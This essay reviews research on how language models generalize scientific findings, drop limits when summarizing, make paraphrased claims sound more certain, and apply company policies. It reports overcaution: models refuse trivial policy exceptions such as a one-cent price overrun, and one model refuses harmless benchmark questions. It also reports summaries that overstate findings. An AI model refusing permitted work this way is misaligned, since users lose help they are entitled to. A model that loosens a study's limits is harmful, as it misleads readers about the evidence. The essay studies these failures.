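Most people who use a model can see its answers but can't inspect its training text or hidden states. Whether they should trust an answer depends on what they need it for. A company that wants to know how customers will read a drug leaflet needs a model that agrees with lay people. A doctor who wants a second reading of a trial needs one that agrees with experts. A patient deciding whether to take the drug needs the correct answer, whether or not lay people or experts would agree with it.

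These standards can conflict in a single case. Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in 400 men in their fifties, and a newspaper reports that "the drug lowers blood pressure". Most lay readers assume it works for women too, while most cardiologists say that nobody knows yet. A model that says it works for women agrees with the lay readers but not the experts. If a later trial shows that the drug does work for women, the model was also correct, but only by luck, because the same assumption would have misled its users about a drug that works only in men. For anyone who has to decide before the later trial, the correct answer is the one the evidence supports at the time.

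### Who does a finding apply to?

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people, experts and two models on 18 real research conclusions, half from psychology and half from biomedicine. Each conclusion had three versions: a generic, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", one in the past tense, and one hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Participants saw one version of each conclusion and used three five-point scales to rate how widely it applied (from only the people studied to all people), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

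Of the 432 people, 192 were lay people with at most an undergraduate degree. The other 240 had graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 runs each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 through their ordinary websites, with a new chat for every response. The table shows how far each group's average ratings of the generic conclusions differed from those of lay people.

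| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The researchers had predicted that lay people would give the highest ratings, but the models' ratings were higher. Neither model's ratings were close to those of lay people, and both were even further from the experts'. The 39 experts from other fields didn't reliably differ from lay people. This suggests that knowing the field makes readers more cautious than having an advanced degree does, but the group was small.

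The models also gave less weight than people did to the past tense, which ties a result to the people studied. When a conclusion was in the past tense instead of the generic form, psychologists' ratings of how widely it applied fell about half a point more than lay people's. The models' ratings fell less than lay people's, if at all.

At the end, participants imagined that a study had found a statistically significant, medium-sized effect of a treatment, and chose the best way to report it. 64% of people chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its runs, often because the wording was direct and easy for non-experts to understand. Many people criticized the same wording as overconfident. DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time, close to the rate among people, even though it had rated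 the conclusions as applying more widely than any other group did.

The models' high ratings may sometimes be justified. DeepSeek often supported its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus. Someone who knows of many trials of statins can reasonably rate the statin sentence higher than someone who imagines a single study. But the psychologists and biomedical researchers also knew the literature in their fields, and they gave lower ratings. Journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Peters and colleagues point out that experts learn to correct for this, while models may not.

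The study can't show who was right, because the researchers didn't establish how widely each finding applies. They could test the reply by sorting the conclusions by strength of evidence. A model that draws on wide knowledge should rate well-tested conclusions much higher than ones that rest on a single study, while a model that rates any scientific-sounding sentence highly would give both high ratings.

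### Summaries that lose their limits

People who read only a summary may never see the limits stated in the original. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was generic, described the results in the present tense, or recommended an action.

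One trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added the claim that the drug is safe.

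Four of the newer models summarized the same 100 medical abstracts under three instructions: a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request not to introduce any inaccuracies. Only 20 of the abstracts had broad conclusions. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
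| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

With the plain request, ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 broad conclusions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40, and the older Claude 2 19. Asking for accuracy increased the number for three of the four models in the table, and it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the whole study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced seven fewer, which may be chance. The researchers compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation.

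Human experts did much better than the models. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These had broad conclusions about as often as the articles did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. If 20% of the human summaries had one, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would, which is less than three times as many. The *Journal Watch* writers are experts writing for other experts, so a university press office might do worse.

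Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on human feedback is partly why models drop the limits of a finding when summarizing it, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident ones that seem to apply widely. Han and colleagues had suspected that the same kind of training made GPT-4 too cautious about drawing conclusions about "all mammals". Both could be right, since a model could be cautious about explicit universal claims and still drop the limits from a summary that never uses the word "all".

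The study measures whether summaries agree with the experts who wrote the papers, not whether they are correct. A broad summary could be true because other research supports it, and a faithful one could repeat an unjustified claim. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the results show models loosening the cautious language of abstracts, not exaggerating the evidence. This is true of some cases. For example, one trial found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and a summary said that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The objection is less convincing for dulaglutide, where a doctor would want to know the dose, but the study counts both cases the same way.

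These models date from 2025 or earlier. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on a related problem, whether rewriting a sentence changes how certain it sounds. Changing "may cause" to "causes", for example, makes a claim more certain without changing whom it covers. Five models, including GPT-5.4-nano and a Claude 4.5 model, rewrote sentences from research papers and radiology reports, and another model judged which version sounded more certain. In a check with 129 people, that model's judgments matched the consensus better than the average person's did.

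When language models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed how certain the findings sounded in 38% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. When they rewrote findings as news, they did so in 44% to 75%. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as less certain. The changes could also build up, as when the Claude model made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues found that people also exaggerated about 30% of scientific findings as they passed them on through the media.

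The two studies differ on whether lowering the temperature helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and recommended the lower setting for important work. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word, which is what a temperature of 0 does, made models more likely to change how certain a claim sounded, usually increasing its certainty. The studies used different models and measured different things, so a low temperature might keep a claim narrow while making it sound more certain.

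Cautious language is also becoming rarer in some of the originals. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. The timing fits the idea that authors' writing tools remove hedges, but doesn't prove it on its own.

### Policies and the extra cent

By contrast, a model that applies a company's policy starts with a broad rule and has to recognize the cases that the rule's author wouldn't have wanted it to cover.

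In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta ten such policies. In one, a shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was torn when it arrived. About 73% of people would accept the return, but the models usually refused. In another, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Here 92% of people would buy it. GPT-4o refused even when told to judge by the consequences, because going a cent over the limit might upset the friend.

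Each policy came with six versions of the exception. People refused less often when the violation was smaller. For example, 91% wouldn't deliver a pizza 15 miles outside the delivery area, but 60% would deliver one 0.01 miles outside it. The models' refusal rates changed much less with the size of the violation. Across the 60 combinations of policy and exception, people refused reliably less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

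Many models can reason with an exception when the prompt states it, as the penguin problems showed. These policies listed no exceptions, so the models had to infer them from each policy's purpose. The shop presumably wants to stop customers from returning shirts they damaged themselves, which is no reason to refuse a shirt that arrived torn.

Other cases are less clear. One policy requires a credit score of at least 580 for a loan, and in the mildest version of the exception the applicant has 579. If a regulator set that limit, the loan officer may have no right to relax it, even by one point. And if every officer relaxed it by one point, the real limit would be 579. So agreeing with the participants doesn't make an answer correct. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may apply policies more strictly than lay people, and that strictness is sometimes desirable, for instance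 when exceptions have serious legal consequences.

The test also allowed only yes-or-no answers. GPT-4o suggested telling the friend about the price, which might be the most sensible thing for an assistant to do, but this counted as a refusal.

### Training on people's explanations

DiSorbo and colleagues tried to make the models' decisions more like people's. They measured the difference between the model's refusal rate and people's for each version of each exception, then averaged the differences. For example, if 8% of people refuse to buy the flour and the model always refuses, the difference is 92 percentage points.

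Prompts didn't help much. When the researchers told models to use a particular ethical theory, the models mostly found reasons within that theory to refuse. Having GPT-4o-mini reason step by step reduced its average gap only from 45.3 to 40.6 points. Fine-tuning on people's answers worked much better:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| People's yes or no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
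| People's answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other policies | 23.6 | 15.8 |

The last row is the most useful result for a company that can't collect examples for every rule, because training on one policy also brought the models' judgments closer to people's on other policies. The models' refusal rates matched people's better when the researchers compared the same version of each exception than when they shuffled the versions, so the models had learned something about which exceptions people find reasonable, as well as to say yes more often.

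It is less clear that explanations are necessary. For GPT-4o, 50 explained answers per policy helped more than 303 yes or no answers. But OpenAI's system rejected many of the training sets, so the two versions of GPT-4o didn't cover quite the same policies. For Gemini, the yes or no answers worked slightly better.

A model trained on lay people's answers also learns lay judgment. A bank that wants its model to judge like a good loan officer would need to train it on answers from good loan officers. The method should work the same way with their answers, but the researchers didn't test that.

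### The same question in different words

A model that accepts a torn shirt today should accept a torn pair of trousers tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of consistency on simple questions. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four questions that required the same skill but differed in details such as names, clause order or picture layout. Eighteen models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated how likely a model was to get 16 answers in a row right, four for each question in a group.

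The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 86% on the stricter test. Small differences in single-answer accuracy became large ones on that test. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 98% to 92%, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% to 63%, partly because it sometimes refused to answer harmless questions.

Repeating a question exposes only some of a model's errors. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time on a single try and 97.5% of the time on four tries in a row at the same question. If its errors had been scattered at random, the four-try figure would have been about 91%. Instead, it got a few questions wrong nearly every time, so asking again would rarely have revealed the mistake. Rewording would have been more useful, because among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any errors had them on only one of the four questions.

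Checking one model's answer against another's can miss errors, because different models often fail on the same wording. In 83 of the 122 groups where at least two models made errors, a single question accounted for at least half of the failed answers.

This is only indirect evidence about rules and exceptions, because none of the questions in Kelly and colleagues' planned inductive reasoning category passed their quality checks. They also selected questions that some model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On groups of questions without pictures, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the stricter test. People answered only one question from each group, so their consistency is unknown.

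One kind of error, found in 8% of the wrong answers, is closer to the penguin problem. The model answered a familiar version of the question and missed what was different. For example, it gave the usual solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. A model that made this error with a policy would apply the usual rule without noticing that the case is unusual.

### Checks a user can make

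The most useful check on a summary is to compare its conclusion with the original's, looking at who took part, the dose, how long the study lasted, and whether its authors recommended anything. These are the kinds of limits that the summaries dropped or went beyond. Telling the model to be accurate doesn't replace this check, because most of the models drew broader conclusions when given that instruction. If a text is rewritten several times, it is better to compare the last version with the original than only with the previous draft, because the radiology sentences became more certain with repeated paraphrasing.

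When a model's judgment matters, a useful check is to ask the question in several wordings, each in a new chat. If the model has to choose between two options, it also helps to swap their order, since GPT-3.5 often chose whichever argument came first. If the wordings are equivalent, conflicting answers mean at least one is wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

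Users can also list any exceptions they know of in the prompt, since models handle exceptions best when the prompt states them. If the task is to work out a rule from examples, listing each example's properties may help, as it did for GPT-4o in the number game. This only works if the list includes the property the rule depends on.

Before a company lets a model apply a policy, it can test the model on cases that range from trivial violations to serious ones. The person responsible for the policy should answer the same cases without seeing the model's answers. If the model refuses a one-cent violation as firmly as a $15 one and that person doesn't, the model needs further training or a human to review its refusals. DiSorbo and colleagues exposed the problem in essentially this way, with lay people in place of the person responsible for the policy.

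Several other sensible precautions remain untested in these studies:

- Explaining the purpose of a policy in the prompt might help a model recognize exceptions. The prompts that failed named an ethical theory, which is much less specific.
- A model could refer doubtful cases to a person. That would help only if it recognized which cases were doubtful, and the yes-or-no format couldn't show whether it did.
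- Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could make models summarize findings in the past tense. The gain might be small, because Peters and colleagues later found that lay people read even past-tense conclusions more broadly than experts do.
- A user could ask whether a statement holds for every case, and then ask for a counterexample. This might expose a generic that the model has treated as a universal claim, but a model that wrongly believes there are no exceptions could fail both questions.
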